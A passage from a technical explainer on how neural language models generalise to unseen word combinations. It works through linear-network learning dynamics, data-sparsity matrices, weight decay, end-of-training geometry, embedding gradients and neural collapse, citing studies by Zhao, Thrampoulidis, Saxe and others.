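where the learning rate sets the unit of time. The growth is slow while a is small, then rapid, and slow again near the end, which produces an S-shaped curve. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. With only one weight matrix, by contrast, the gap s − a shrinks at the same rate for every component, so all of them are learned more or less together.

Applied to the three phrases, with both components starting at a strength of 0.001, the equation gives these scores after "three":

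| Time | Larger component learned | Smaller component learned | teams | groups | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 5% | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 4.5 | 89% | 24% | 0.48 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| 6 | 99% | 64% | 0.60 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| 9 | 100% | 98% | 0.66 | −0.33 | −0.34 |

The lead of "groups" over "other" rises to about 0.33 and then almost disappears. The score of "groups" itself never rises above zero. Because "groups" follows "four", it gets a smaller penalty after "three" than words that follow neither number.

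The same rise and fall appears in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), where a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network first learns what animals have in common and only later what distinguishes birds from fish. In between, its score for "can fly" rises for the salmon, although no training example pairs salmon with flying, and then falls again. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. The guess is wrong for the salmon and right for "three groups", but in both cases the combination is missing from the training data and similar items have it, so the network cannot distinguish an impossible combination from one that the corpus happens to lack.

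### From linear networks to next-word prediction

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) noticed in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that the unconstrained features model is a network of the kind Saxe and colleagues solved. Each training context has its own input, a list of zeros with a single 1, so the inputs are perpendicular. The first weight matrix holds the context vectors and the second holds the output vectors.

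To use the solution, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the cross-entropy loss with a squared loss and train the scores to match what they call the data-sparsity matrix. To build this matrix, they put a 1 wherever a word follows a context at least once and a 0 elsewhere, then subtract each column's average from its entries. They chose it because, by an earlier theorem, it approximates the direction of the logits at the end of training with cross-entropy. For the three phrases, it is the same as the matrix above because each phrase occurs once.

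For other corpora the two matrices can differ, because the gradient counts every occurrence of a phrase and the data-sparsity matrix does not. If "three teams" occurred ten times and the other phrases once, the data-sparsity matrix would stay the same, but the largest component of the first gradient would belong almost entirely to "three". In that component, the score of "groups" after "three" would exceed that of "other" by less than 1 percent of the score of "teams". When each phrase occurs once, that gap is as large as the score of "teams". The change is sensible, because ten cases of "three teams" and none of "three groups" are stronger evidence against "groups" than a single case is. Since the counts matter early in training, predictions from the data-sparsity matrix need not hold then.

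The paper's main example uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The subjects are animals and plants, and the attributes are phrases such as "lives in water" or "grows roots". The largest component of the data-sparsity matrix separates animals from plants, and the second largest separates mammals such as dogs and cats from other animals such as trout and eagles. Zhao and Thrampoulidis then trained a two-layer transformer and checked which set of subjects its predictions matched for each attribute. By epoch 20 it had learned broad sets such as "animals" and "plants", and between epochs 40 and 200 it learned narrower ones such as the organisms that live in water.

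In a test with images of handwritten digits, two classes had 100 training examples each and two had 10 each. The network first assigned every image to one of the large classes. By step 13 it could tell the large classes apart. At step 55 it still confused the two small classes with each other, but by about step 60 it classified everything correctly. This is the order expected from the sizes of the singular values. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also calculated what happens in the squared-loss model if each example from a large class counts for less, so that all the singular values become equal. All components should then develop at the same time, and in their simulation they did. This is the best evidence that the singular values cause the order, because only the weights of the examples changed.

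Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiments on ordinary text examine what the components mean, not when the model learns them. They took 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six words and a vocabulary of 1,000 words from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most single components had no recognisable meaning. Sorting words by the signs of their weights in the five to seven largest components produced clear groups, such as past-tense verbs and proper names in the stories, and months and numbers in the articles. Contexts had the same signs as the kinds of words that follow them, so those ending in "want to" or "have to" matched infinitives, and those with "was so" or "was very" matched adjectives. The full matrix for GPT-2 would have been too large to decompose, so they sorted words by the components of the model's own output vectors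 and again found groups with recognisable meanings. They identified the groups by looking at word clouds, and many sign combinations do not correspond to any clear group, so the results show that meaningful groups exist but not how common they are.

### What changes with cross-entropy

Language models train with cross-entropy, where the softmax makes every probability depend on all the logits, so progress on one component changes the gradient for the others. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) works out these dynamics for the special case in which every context has a single correct label and all labels are equally common. The components follow the S-shaped curves of the squared loss only while the logits are small. After that they influence each other, and training can stay for a very long time near a state that contains only some of them, because progress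 slows exponentially as the logits grow. For linear networks, the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether components develop one after another when all of them interact.

In this example, the pull on the contexts can reverse. Suppose the model gives "teams", "groups" and "other" the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after both "three" and "four". "Teams" is then at the best value that a shared distribution allows. The gradient pushes the logits in the direction (0.33, −0.24, −0.09) for "three" and (−0.33, 0.51, −0.18) for "four". Both contexts pushed "teams" up and "other" down at the start, but now "three" pushes "teams" up and "groups" down while "four" does the opposite. The loss can fall much further only if the two contexts separate.

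Simulations suggest that the order of learning stays the same with cross-entropy. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained the unconstrained features model with this loss, the singular values of the logits grew without limit instead of levelling off, but the largest ones began to grow first and stayed the largest. The evidence from language models of realistic size is less direct. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked the output vectors of the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The ten most important directions among the output vectors changed most between steps 128 and 512, very early in training. Change in the 50 most important directions peaked one saved copy later. This fits the idea that large components form first, although the study measured only the directions and didn't connect them to components of the training data.

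### What keeps "three groups" alive

If the model learns the larger component first, the simplest way to preserve the generalisation is to stop training before the smaller one catches up. In this method, called early stopping, the developer checks the loss on text outside the training corpus and stops training when that loss no longer falls. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) includes a proof that, in linear networks whose weights start out vanishingly small, there is a period in which one component is complete and the next smaller one is still negligible. The starting values in the table above are larger, so the separation is only partial. At time 4.5, the model has learned 89 percent of the larger component and 24 percent of the smaller one.

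A narrow model can keep the generalisation permanently. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2013 that a linear network with k hidden units ends up with only the k largest components. If the context vectors in the three-phrase example have a single component, the model ranks "groups" above "other" after "three" however long training lasts. A language model's context vectors have far fewer components than its vocabulary has words, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that language models also keep the largest components of the data-sparsity matrix. They tested this only with the squared loss on a small artificial dataset, where a model of width three kept the three largest components.

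The idea also works without a neural network. *Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles* (Parikh, Dyer and colleagues, 2013) approximates tables of n-gram counts with a limited number of components. With one component, the approximation reproduces the overall word frequencies, and with the full number it reproduces the bigram counts. An intermediate number gives something like a "1.5-gram", in which the next word depends only coarsely on the previous one. Their models, which mix several such tables, predicted new text better than Kneser–Ney smoothing, one of the strongest methods for n-gram models.

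With cross-entropy, a narrow model guarantees less. Suppose the output vectors of "teams", "groups" and "other" are the single numbers 1, 0.9 and 0, and the context vectors of "four" and "three" are 5 and 50. After "four", the three words have probabilities 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004, but after "three", "groups" has a probability of only 0.007. "Groups" is still far more probable than "other", as it must be in a model with one component and no biases that fits the corpus well. But its probability can become arbitrarily small if the context vectors can grow without limit.

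Weight decay prevents that growth by adding to the loss a penalty on the squared lengths of all vectors. For a product of two matrices, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Under squared loss with a factor of one half, the best solution is found by subtracting a fixed amount from every singular value and dropping any component whose singular value would fall below zero. In the three-phrase example, a nuclear-norm penalty of 0.3 reduces the larger singular value by 30%, from 1 to 0.7, and the smaller one by about half, from 0.577 to 0.277. The column for "three" becomes (0.43, −0.16, −0.27), so "groups" is ahead of "other" by 0.11 even after training has converged.

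As the penalty increases, the lead of "groups" grows to a maximum of 0.21 at a penalty of 0.577, where the smaller component disappears. Beyond that the lead shrinks, and at a penalty of 1 the model learns nothing. Without a penalty, a model that is wide enough and trains for long enough treats "groups" and "other" alike after "three". The explanation of why the model generalises to "three groups" therefore needs, as well as the softmax, the order in which training builds up the components and some limit that keeps the model from fitting the corpus perfectly.

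## The geometry reached at the end of training

Early stopping, a narrow model and weight decay all keep a model from fitting its corpus perfectly. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) work out where the context vectors end up when nothing prevents a perfect fit. They find that a vector's direction then depends on which words follow the context, but not on how often each one does. Contexts with exactly the same followers have vectors that point the same way, while contexts that share only some followers, such as "three" and "four", have vectors that are partly aligned.

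### A model with free context vectors

The analysis uses the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the encoder and gives each distinct context in the training text its own vector, which training can move freely. The reasoning is that a large enough network can produce almost any arrangement of vectors for its training contexts, so it should produce the one with the lowest loss.

The training text enters this model only through two sets of numbers. One is π_j, the share of training examples that have context j. The other is p(w | j), the proportion of those examples in which the next word is w. Training minimises

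−Σ_j π_j Σ_w p(w | j) log P(w | j) + (λ/2) (Σ_w ‖u_w‖² + Σ_j ‖h_j‖²)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and the second is weight decay of strength λ.

The support matrix S has a row for each of the V words in the vocabulary and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context at least once and 0 otherwise. Most entries are 0. For example, "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" may follow "She is excellent at her role as a", but "run" will not (Thrampoulidis, 2024, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*). Subtracting each column's average turns S into the data-sparsity matrix S̃ that Zhao and Thrampoulidis used.

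### Why weight decay stands in for long training

Without weight decay, the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the followers, which is 0.462 for the three phrases. A model reaches this limit when its probabilities equal the proportions in the training text. If some word never follows some context, no model with finite vectors can do this, because the softmax gives every word a positive probability. Training then has no end point, and the vectors keep getting longer as the loss slowly falls. They can grow in many different directions and still approach the same limit.

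With weight decay of any strength λ above zero, there is a well-defined best solution with finite vectors. As λ shrinks, these vectors get longer and the solution's loss approaches the entropy. Zhao and colleagues follow the solution as λ goes to zero and use its limiting direction to predict where gradient descent goes after very many steps without weight decay.

*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that the two agree for certain convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Thrampoulidis studied gradient descent directly in a model that trains only the output vectors and keeps the context vectors fixed, and found the same kind of limit that Zhao and colleagues derive. When both sets of vectors are trained, the problem is no longer convex, and Zhao and colleagues describe using the regularization path in place of gradient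 descent as a heuristic.

### The two parts of the logits

Let L be the matrix of all logits, with a row for each word and a column for each context. If the context vectors have at least V components, then as λ goes to zero L takes the form

L ≈ F + R · G

where F and G are fixed matrices and R is a number that grows without limit.

The finite part, F, sets the log-odds among the followers of each context. For any two followers w and w′ of context j,

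F[w, j] − F[w′, j] = log [p(w | j) / p(w′ | j)]

and F is zero for every word that does not follow j. For example, if "teams" follows "four" three times as often as "groups" does, their log-odds are log 3, or 1.10. F then has the entry 0.55 for "teams" and −0.55 for "groups".

The growing part, R · G, separates the followers from all other words. Of all matrices that meet two conditions, G has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values):

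- In each column, all followers of the context have the same entry.
- In each column, the entry of every follower exceeds the entry of every other word by at least 1.

The followers must be equal in G because R multiplies any difference between them. As R grows, even a slight difference would give one follower nearly all the probability, whatever the proportions in the text. The gap of at least 1 becomes at least R in the logits, so the probability of the other words shrinks roughly like exp(−R). A small nuclear norm means a small weight-decay penalty, so the solution widens the gap with the lowest possible penalty.

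Neither p(w | j) nor π_j appears in the conditions on G, so G depends only on the support sets. As R grows, R · G becomes much larger than F and determines the directions of the vectors. Repeating "three teams" ten times changes what the model learns early in training but not the final directions.

The singular value decomposition of G gives these directions. Each context has one column weight in each component of the decomposition. Multiplying each weight by the square root of that component's singular value gives the coordinates of the context vector, up to its overall length and a rotation of the whole space. The row weights give the output vectors in the same way.

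### Contexts with the same followers

If two contexts have the same support set, their columns of G must satisfy the same conditions. Swapping the two columns leaves the nuclear norm unchanged, and averaging the original matrix with the swapped one cannot increase it. So at least one solution has equal columns for both contexts, and in that solution their context vectors have the same final direction. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse.

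The result is consistent with F, which makes the model predict the right proportions, because the angle between the context vectors goes to zero but the vectors never become equal. Suppose "teams" makes up three quarters of the followers of "four" and "groups" one quarter, and the proportions are reversed for "five". The model has to make different predictions after "four" and "five", so their context vectors can't be equal.

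A small calculation makes this concrete. Let the vocabulary consist of "teams", "groups" and one other word that follows neither number. The shortest vectors that produce the logits F + R · G then need only two components:

| R | h(four) | h(five) | Cosine | "teams" after "four" | "teams" after "five" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.40, 0.74) | (2.40, −0.74) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | (7.60, 0.74) | (7.60, −0.74) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
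| 1,000 | (24.03, 0.74) | (24.03, −0.74) | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first component is the same for both contexts and keeps growing, which pushes down the probability of the other word. The second component sets the log-odds between "teams" and "groups" and stays the same size. The distance between the two vectors is 1.48 in every row, but it shrinks relative to their length. So a measure based on angles shows the collapse, while the Euclidean distance that Cho uses does not.

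The angle shrinks much more slowly than the loss. At R = 10 the other word has a probability of only 0.00002 and the loss is within about 0.00002 of its limit, so the further growth that takes the cosine from 0.83 to 1 can lower the loss by no more than that. The gradient driving this growth shrinks with the other word's probability, so a training run that ends when the loss levels off can leave the contexts well short of full alignment.

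The vectors need more than a shared support set to be equal in length as well as direction. A theorem in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) shows that two tokens receive the same embedding if they have the same distribution over contexts. Tokens with different distributions have different embeddings as long as the prediction error is small enough.

### Similarity as the number of shared followers

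Most pairs of contexts share some followers but not all. Finding G requires solving an optimisation problem that quickly takes too much computation as the corpus grows, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using S̃ instead. S̃ always meets both conditions on G, because in each column every follower's entry is exactly 1 greater than every non-follower's. However, its nuclear norm is not always the smallest possible.

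They also provide a test of whether S̃ can serve as G. The test replaces every singular value in the singular value decomposition of S̃ with 1 and multiplies the factors back together. If the resulting matrix has a negative entry wherever a word does not follow a context, S̃ has the smallest nuclear norm and can serve as G.

Their proxy for the similarity of two contexts is the inner product of the two columns of S̃. If the contexts have n_j and n_k followers and share n_jk of them, this inner product is

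n_jk − n_j n_k / V

Dividing the inner product of two columns by their lengths gives their cosine. With a large vocabulary the subtracted term is small, so similarity grows with the number of shared followers. The same calculation on the rows of S̃ shows that two words have similar output vectors if they follow many of the same contexts.

The proxy gives the exact cosine in one symmetric case. Suppose the vocabulary has 30 words, every context has three followers, and each of the 4,060 possible sets of three words belongs to exactly one context. Two contexts then have a cosine of 0.63 if they share two followers, 0.26 if they share one, and −0.11 if they share none.

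The proxy is exact in this case because all the singular values are equal. In general, the inner products of the context vectors weight each component by its singular value, while the proxy weights it by the square of that value. The proxy therefore gives too much weight to the largest components.

### "Three" and "four" at the end of training

Zhao and colleagues do not discuss Cho's corpus, but their test is easy to apply to "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups". The data-sparsity matrix of this corpus has singular values of 1 and 0.577. Replacing both by 1 gives

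| | three | four |
|---|---|---|
| teams | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| groups | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| other | −0.21 | −0.79 |

The words "groups" and "other" never follow "three", and "other" never follows "four". The entries for these three pairs are all negative, so the corpus passes the test and S̃ is the exact solution.

The two contexts have equal weights in the larger component and opposite weights in the smaller one, so the cosine between their final vectors is (1 − 0.577)/(1 + 0.577), or 0.27. "Three" and "four" therefore end up about 74 degrees apart, after coming together early in training. The proxy squares the singular values, so it gives a cosine of (1 − 0.333)/(1 + 0.333), or 0.5.

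A vocabulary of three words is unrealistically small. If we add many thousands of words that follow neither number, the corpus still passes the test, but the cosine rises to 0.41 and the proxy to 0.71. With either vocabulary, the contexts share one follower and are partly aligned but far from coinciding.

The remaining alignment does little to make "groups" more likely after "three". In S̃, "groups" and "other" are tied after "three". Although h(three) still points partly in the direction of h(four), the output vectors have adjusted so that the growing part of the logits is the same for both unseen words. In any corpus that passes the test, among the words that never followed a given context, the growing part is no larger for those that followed similar contexts.

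A trace of the preference survives in smaller terms that R · G leaves out. In the best solution for a given λ, the pull of the loss on each logit exactly balances the pull of weight decay. So as λ goes to zero, the probabilities of the unseen words after a context become proportional to the sizes of their entries in the table above. In that limit, "groups" is about 2.7 times as probable as "other" after "three". But both probabilities shrink roughly in proportion to λ. At λ = 0.00001 they are about 0.000017 and 0.000007, so the model gives "three groups" almost no probability.

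### Experiments on small datasets

Zhao and colleagues first tested their predictions on a model with free context vectors, using 10 words, 95 contexts and vectors with 10 components. They fixed the support sets and drew the proportions of the followers at random. They trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, with a weight decay of 0.00001, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy, 1.04. The vectors kept growing, the log-odds among followers stayed close to those in the data, and the logits took on the pattern of S̃, which passes the optimality test here. Gradient descent therefore found the predicted solution, at least in this small problem. Since the run included some weight decay, it doesn't show what happens without any.

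A transformer has to compute its context vectors with an encoder, so the predictions could easily fail. Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-layer transformer of width 128 on a simplified version of the TinyStories children's stories. The dataset had 104 words, about 3,050 examples and about 400 distinct five-word contexts. They again trained until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy. The cosines between context vectors formed nearly the same pattern in the transformer, in a free-vector model trained on the same data, in the solution G and in the proxy. The transformer's agreement with both predictions, scored with a measure of structural similarity from image processing, rose towards 1 as training progressed. The final pattern was already visible early in training.

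Many of the similarities made linguistic sense. "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned vectors, and similar sets of words can follow both. The output vectors for verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" were similar to one another, as were those for adjectives such as "clever" and "furry".

However, the dataset was favourable to the theory. To get many contexts with the same support set, Zhao and colleagues took frequent contexts from the stories, replaced words in them with synonyms and gave the new contexts the same next words. In ordinary text, fewer contexts share exactly the same set of several next words.

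In a test closer to ordinary text, Zhao and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer of width 256 on 100 unaltered stories. The vocabulary had 128 tokens, and there were about 100,000 distinct contexts of six tokens. The entropy was only 0.31, equivalent to a choice among about 1.4 equally likely tokens, which suggests that most contexts had a single follower. They compared ten contexts for each of ten support sets, choosing sets with more than two tokens because large sets make the pattern among contexts easier to see. Contexts with the same support set had closely aligned vectors, and contexts with no followers in common had low cosines. The output vectors showed no visible pattern. Because the support sets were chosen for their size, the result may not be typical of the other contexts.

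### Which assumptions large language models break

The theorem assumes that context vectors have at least as many components as the vocabulary has words (one fewer is enough). Any logit matrix can then be written as a product of output vectors and context vectors, so the problem is convex when solved for the logits directly. In large language models, context vectors have far fewer components. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) counted 26,413 GPT-2 Small tokens that each occurred at least 50 times as the next token in a sample of Wikipedia text. The model's context vectors have 768 components, about one for every 34 of these tokens.

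Zhao and colleagues expect the result to carry over to narrower models if G itself has few components. To test this, they trained 10-layer transformers with final context vectors of 128 and 64 components on the simplified TinyStories data, which has 104 words. The narrower model approached the entropy more slowly but arrived at a similar geometry. The comparison is imperfect because both models had an inner width of 64 and used an extra linear layer to reach the final size. A linear layer can't create new independent dimensions, so the wider model's context vectors also varied in only 64 directions. Both models were in effect narrower than the vocabulary, and both reproduced the pattern. This is encouraging, but GPT-2's vocabulary is much larger relative to its width than the vocabulary in this test.

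Large models also don't train to the entropy limit, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A useful model has to stop short of it, because unseen n-grams have zero probability there. Even on small datasets the limit can be hard to reach. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the 4-layer transformer with a 20-layer network without attention, which had about eight times as many parameters, the loss got no closer than about 0.01 to the entropy. The network reproduced the coarse pattern of similarities but not the fine detail.

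Many transformers also rescale the context vector to a standard length before the output layer, which limits how much it can grow. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this rescaling is why the context vectors in their transformers grew more slowly than those in the free-vector model. The logits can still grow as the output vectors get longer.

Large models depart from the assumption of free context vectors in a different way. A large encoder may be able to place its training contexts almost anywhere, but it computes each vector from the context's words, which can make vectors similar for reasons unrelated to what follows the contexts. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this in an 8-layer transformer that they trained on 200 stories, one character at a time, with contexts of 1 to 16 characters. The coarse pattern matched the proxy, but contexts that ended in the same characters had similar vectors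 on average even when their support sets differed. They could not tell whether the network was too small to separate these contexts or training had failed to separate them.

The unconstrained features model can't produce this effect, because it contains no information about the words that make up a context. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out this limitation and add that nearly all long contexts in a training corpus occur only once. Each of these contexts has a single follower, so the support sets of any two are either identical or disjoint. The unconstrained features model also has no vector for a context that never occurs in the training text.

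## How a context never seen before finds its place

A real language model's encoder computes a vector for any context from its words. The softmax loss acts only on contexts in the training text, but the resulting changes to the input embeddings and the matrix H also move the vectors of new contexts. Whether a new context ends up near others with similar continuations depends on how training has changed these shared parameters.

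### How "cat" and "dog" come together

In the example from Bengio and colleagues, the corpus contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom" but not "A dog was running in a room". Only one of the seven words matches, so the sentences are almost unrelated by a count of matching words. Training on the first sentence doesn't move "dog" towards "cat", because each training step updates only the input embeddings of words in the context. The similarity between their embeddings has to come from other sentences, such as "the cat is asleep" and "the dog is asleep".

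Suppose the word v is at position p of a context c, and the next word is y. Gradient descent moves the context vector along g(c) = u_y − Σ_w P(w | c) u_w, as in the three-phrase example. The chain rule carries this movement back through the tanh and through H_p, the part of H that multiplies position p:

e_v moves along H_pᵀ [(1 − h(c)²) ∘ g(c)]

The square and the product ∘ work component by component, and 1 − h(c)² is the slope of the tanh. Early in training, the components of h(c) are close to zero and all words are about equally probable. The direction is then roughly H_pᵀ(u_y − ū), where ū is the average output vector. This direction depends on the context position and the next word, but not on v. So if "cat" and "dog" occur equally often for each combination of position and next word, training pushes both embeddings in the same direction by the same amount.

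Equal updates bring the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" closer in angle but not in distance. For example, if two embeddings of length 1 are at right angles and the same perpendicular vector of length 5 is added to both, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.96, but they remain 1.41 apart. Weight decay, which Bengio and colleagues applied to the input embeddings, reduces this distance by shrinking every vector slightly at each step. The updates keep restoring what the two embeddings have in common but not the difference between them, so the difference fades.

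*Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) derives a similar rule for models that add up the input embeddings of the context words. Training moves a word's input embedding towards the output vectors of the words that come next, in proportion to how often each does. The rule also holds for transformers, where the input embedding reaches the output layer directly as well as through the attention layers. In transformers that Yao and Xu trained on real text, words with similar embeddings tended to have similar followers, most clearly among the most similar pairs.

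A word's embedding is shaped by the words that occur with it as well as those that follow it. Yao and Xu trained small networks on sums in which a number between 101 and 140 came with two "anchors" between 11 and 20. When the anchors differed in the answers they led to, their embeddings quickly fell into numerical order. The order still emerged, though more slowly, when all anchors had the same distribution of answers but occurred with different numbers. The gradient contains a second term, weak at first, that depends on which words occur together in a context.

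A third version used modular addition, where totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. The anchors all had the same answers and the same companions, and differed only in which answer went with which companion. A model that only added up the embeddings gave all the anchors embeddings that pointed in nearly the same direction, and it never learned the task. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer did learn it.

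*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) explains why a network takes longer to learn the effect of a combination of words than that of a single word. The paper splits the gradient for an input embedding into terms that involve the word and its follower alone, then one other context word, then two, and so on. Each extra word multiplies the term by another number about the size of an embedding component. If the components start at around 0.01, each extra word makes the term about 100 times smaller. This difference disappears as the embeddings grow. In a network that learned to add two numbers, the embeddings first formed a line in numerical order and later also separated odd from even. In text, the same order of learning would group words first by what follows them overall, and only later by what follows them when particular other words are in the context.

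### From a small change of embedding to a small change of prediction

Bengio and colleagues attribute generalisation to smoothness, meaning that a small change in an input embedding causes only a small change in the probabilities. For a model with one tanh layer, the earlier bound from context vectors to probabilities gives a limit on the size of that change.

Replacing "cat" with "dog" changes only one stretch of x(c), by the difference between the two embeddings. Let ‖H‖ be the largest factor by which H stretches any vector. The input to the tanh then changes by at most ‖H‖ times the distance between the embeddings, and the tanh never enlarges a difference. For any two contexts j and k and any next word w,

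|log P(w | j) − log P(w | k)| ≤ 2U ‖H‖ ‖x(j) − x(k)‖

where U is again the length of the longest output vector. With U = 2, ‖H‖ = 1.5 and embeddings 0.1 apart, the log-probability changes by at most 0.6, so the probability changes by a factor of at most 1.8. If "bedroom" has a probability of 0.1 after "The cat is walking in the", it must have at least 0.055 after "The dog is walking in the".

Bengio's second sentence begins "A dog was running in a", which differs from the first six words of the first sentence in five places. If the embeddings are 0.1 apart in each of these places, the vectors x(c) are √5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22 apart, and the factor grows to 3.8. The effect of the final change, from "bedroom" to "room", depends on the output vectors of those two words.

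Swapping the six pairs of words independently gives 64 sentences. If the corpus contains just one of them, training on it raises the probability of the other 63. Bengio and colleagues rely on this effect to handle the huge number of possible n-grams.

The bound depends on ‖H‖ as well as on the embeddings, so close embeddings guarantee little if H stretches differences a lot. The bound also weakens with depth. Twelve tanh layers that each stretch differences by a factor of up to 1.5 could together enlarge them 130-fold, and the bound would then allow almost any change in the probabilities for embeddings 0.1 apart. A deep network may still respond smoothly to its input, but this argument doesn't prove it.

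### What good word vectors make possible

In the limiting case, interchangeable words have identical embeddings. *Why can neural language models solve next-word prediction?* (Nandakumar, Mi and Liu, 2023) builds a model of this kind by hand. In its artificial languages, every word belongs to one group, and a sentence is correct if its sequence of groups matches one of a fixed set of patterns. The paper's example takes two patterns from sentences based on the Harry Potter books. "Harry woke at five o'clock" can become "Ron woke at seven o'clock", because "Ron" is in the same group as "Harry" and "seven" is in the same group as "five". With 78 words in 29 groups, the two patterns produce 7,980 sentences.

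The embedding layer gives all words in a group the same vector, which can be as small as a single number. The rest of the network has to handle only the two patterns, not the thousands of sentences. Nandakumar and colleagues prove that two hidden layers can store the correct set of next words for every beginning of a sentence. By their formula, the Harry Potter example needs 113 units in each layer. They call this zero error, though with a softmax the error can only get arbitrarily close to zero.

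The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It assumes that words are interchangeable everywhere and that the list of patterns is complete. Nandakumar and colleagues note that a model of real language would have to recognise valid patterns it had never encountered.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) replaces identical vectors with nearby ones. In its example, a model should predict much the same next words after "I feel really happy to" as after "I am very glad to". To express this, the paper assumes that text is generated by a process in which each word has an unknown embedding and the logits are a smooth function of the embeddings of the last few words. Part of this function is the same for all documents and represents general regularities of language, while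 another part varies between documents and represents the topic.

Under these assumptions, they bound the expected KL divergence between the true next-word distribution and that of the transformer that best fits n training documents. Up to constants and logarithms, learning the embeddings contributes V/n to the bound, where V is the vocabulary size. Learning the part that all documents share contributes

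n^(−2β / (2β + mr))

where m is the number of components in an embedding, r the number of preceding words that matter, and β the degree of smoothness. Further terms shrink as documents get longer and the vocabulary grows.

How quickly this term shrinks with more documents depends heavily on β. With m = 10, r = 3 and β = 1, the exponent is −1/16, so halving the term takes 65,536 times as many documents. With β = 15, it takes only four times as many.

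Smoothness here is an assumption about language, not a result of training. With a fixed vocabulary, the assumption rules nothing out, because a smooth function can pass through any finite set of points. Kong and colleagues therefore let the vocabulary grow while keeping the degree of smoothness fixed. Their process also keeps the logits within fixed limits, so it can't reproduce the negligible probability that most words have in real text.

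### When nearly every context is unique

Both results start from word vectors that already reflect which words are alike. Training can find such vectors if similar words are followed by some of the same words, but the theory of the end of training raises a doubt about long contexts. Nearly every long context occurs only once, so its training target is one-hot, meaning that it puts all probability on a single next word. A reader who sees "Mary broke the" expects some rigid, medium-sized object, but the corpus contains only one next word for the whole text up to that point.

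Research on image classifiers suggests what happens to the vectors in that case. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven sets of images and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer vectors, which correspond to context vectors, settled into a pattern that they named neural collapse:

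- All training examples with the same label converge to one point, their class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, when measured from their overall average. With K labels, the cosine between any two of them is −1/(K − 1).
- The output vector of each label points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network chooses the label with the nearest class mean.

If every context has one follower and all followers are equally common, the support-set results imply the same geometry. A context before "cup" would then be as far from one before "mug" as from one before "Tuesday", so the vectors would not reflect what "cup" and "mug" have in common.

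Collapse can still occur in a real encoder, which cannot move each context vector independently. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove that the lowest-loss solutions are approximately collapsed in deep networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and that the approximation improves with depth. Their experiments on images and text show the same trend.

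The evidence on how collapse affects generalisation is mixed. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images improved as collapse progressed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a network whose vectors collapsed on the training images but not on new ones. It also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse results on new data.

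### Three artificial languages

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues study how language models can learn similarities between contexts when every label is one-hot. They trained transformers on three artificial languages in which each context is unique but shares hidden attributes with others. The models predicted only the last word of each sequence, so they could not learn from short, repeated contexts.

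The simplest language has two colours and four shapes. A context consists of an identification number, a shade and a variety of shape. For example, the context "768 dark_red small_circle" is followed by the word "red_circle". There are 800 contexts, each with its own number, and eight possible next words. To the model, "red_circle" and "red_square" are separate words with nothing in common.

Each sentence in the second language has a determiner, adjectives, a subject and a verb, and the model predicts the object. Subjects and verbs are each divided into ten classes, and each combination of subject class and verb class has its own class of objects. English has similar restrictions. After "The cat devoured the", for example, "tuna" is more plausible than "cookie". Some verb classes are much more common than others, as in natural language. Identification numbers again make every context unique.

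In the third language, brackets mark a tree structure, and the category of the last word depends on an earlier word that c-commands it. A word c-commands its neighbour in the tree and everything inside that neighbour. Linguists use this relation to describe, for example, which noun a pronoun can refer to. The earlier word need not be the most recent one. In one sequence, "4" determines the category of the last word, although "1" and "3" come in between.

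Zhao and colleagues examined how a model arranges its contexts by computing the inner product of the last-layer vectors for every pair of training contexts. They then correlated this table with two ideal tables. In the semantic table, the similarity of two contexts is the number of hidden attributes they share. In the label table, it is 1 if they have the same next word and 0 otherwise, the pattern neural collapse predicts. For the second language, they adjusted the label table for unequal word frequencies.

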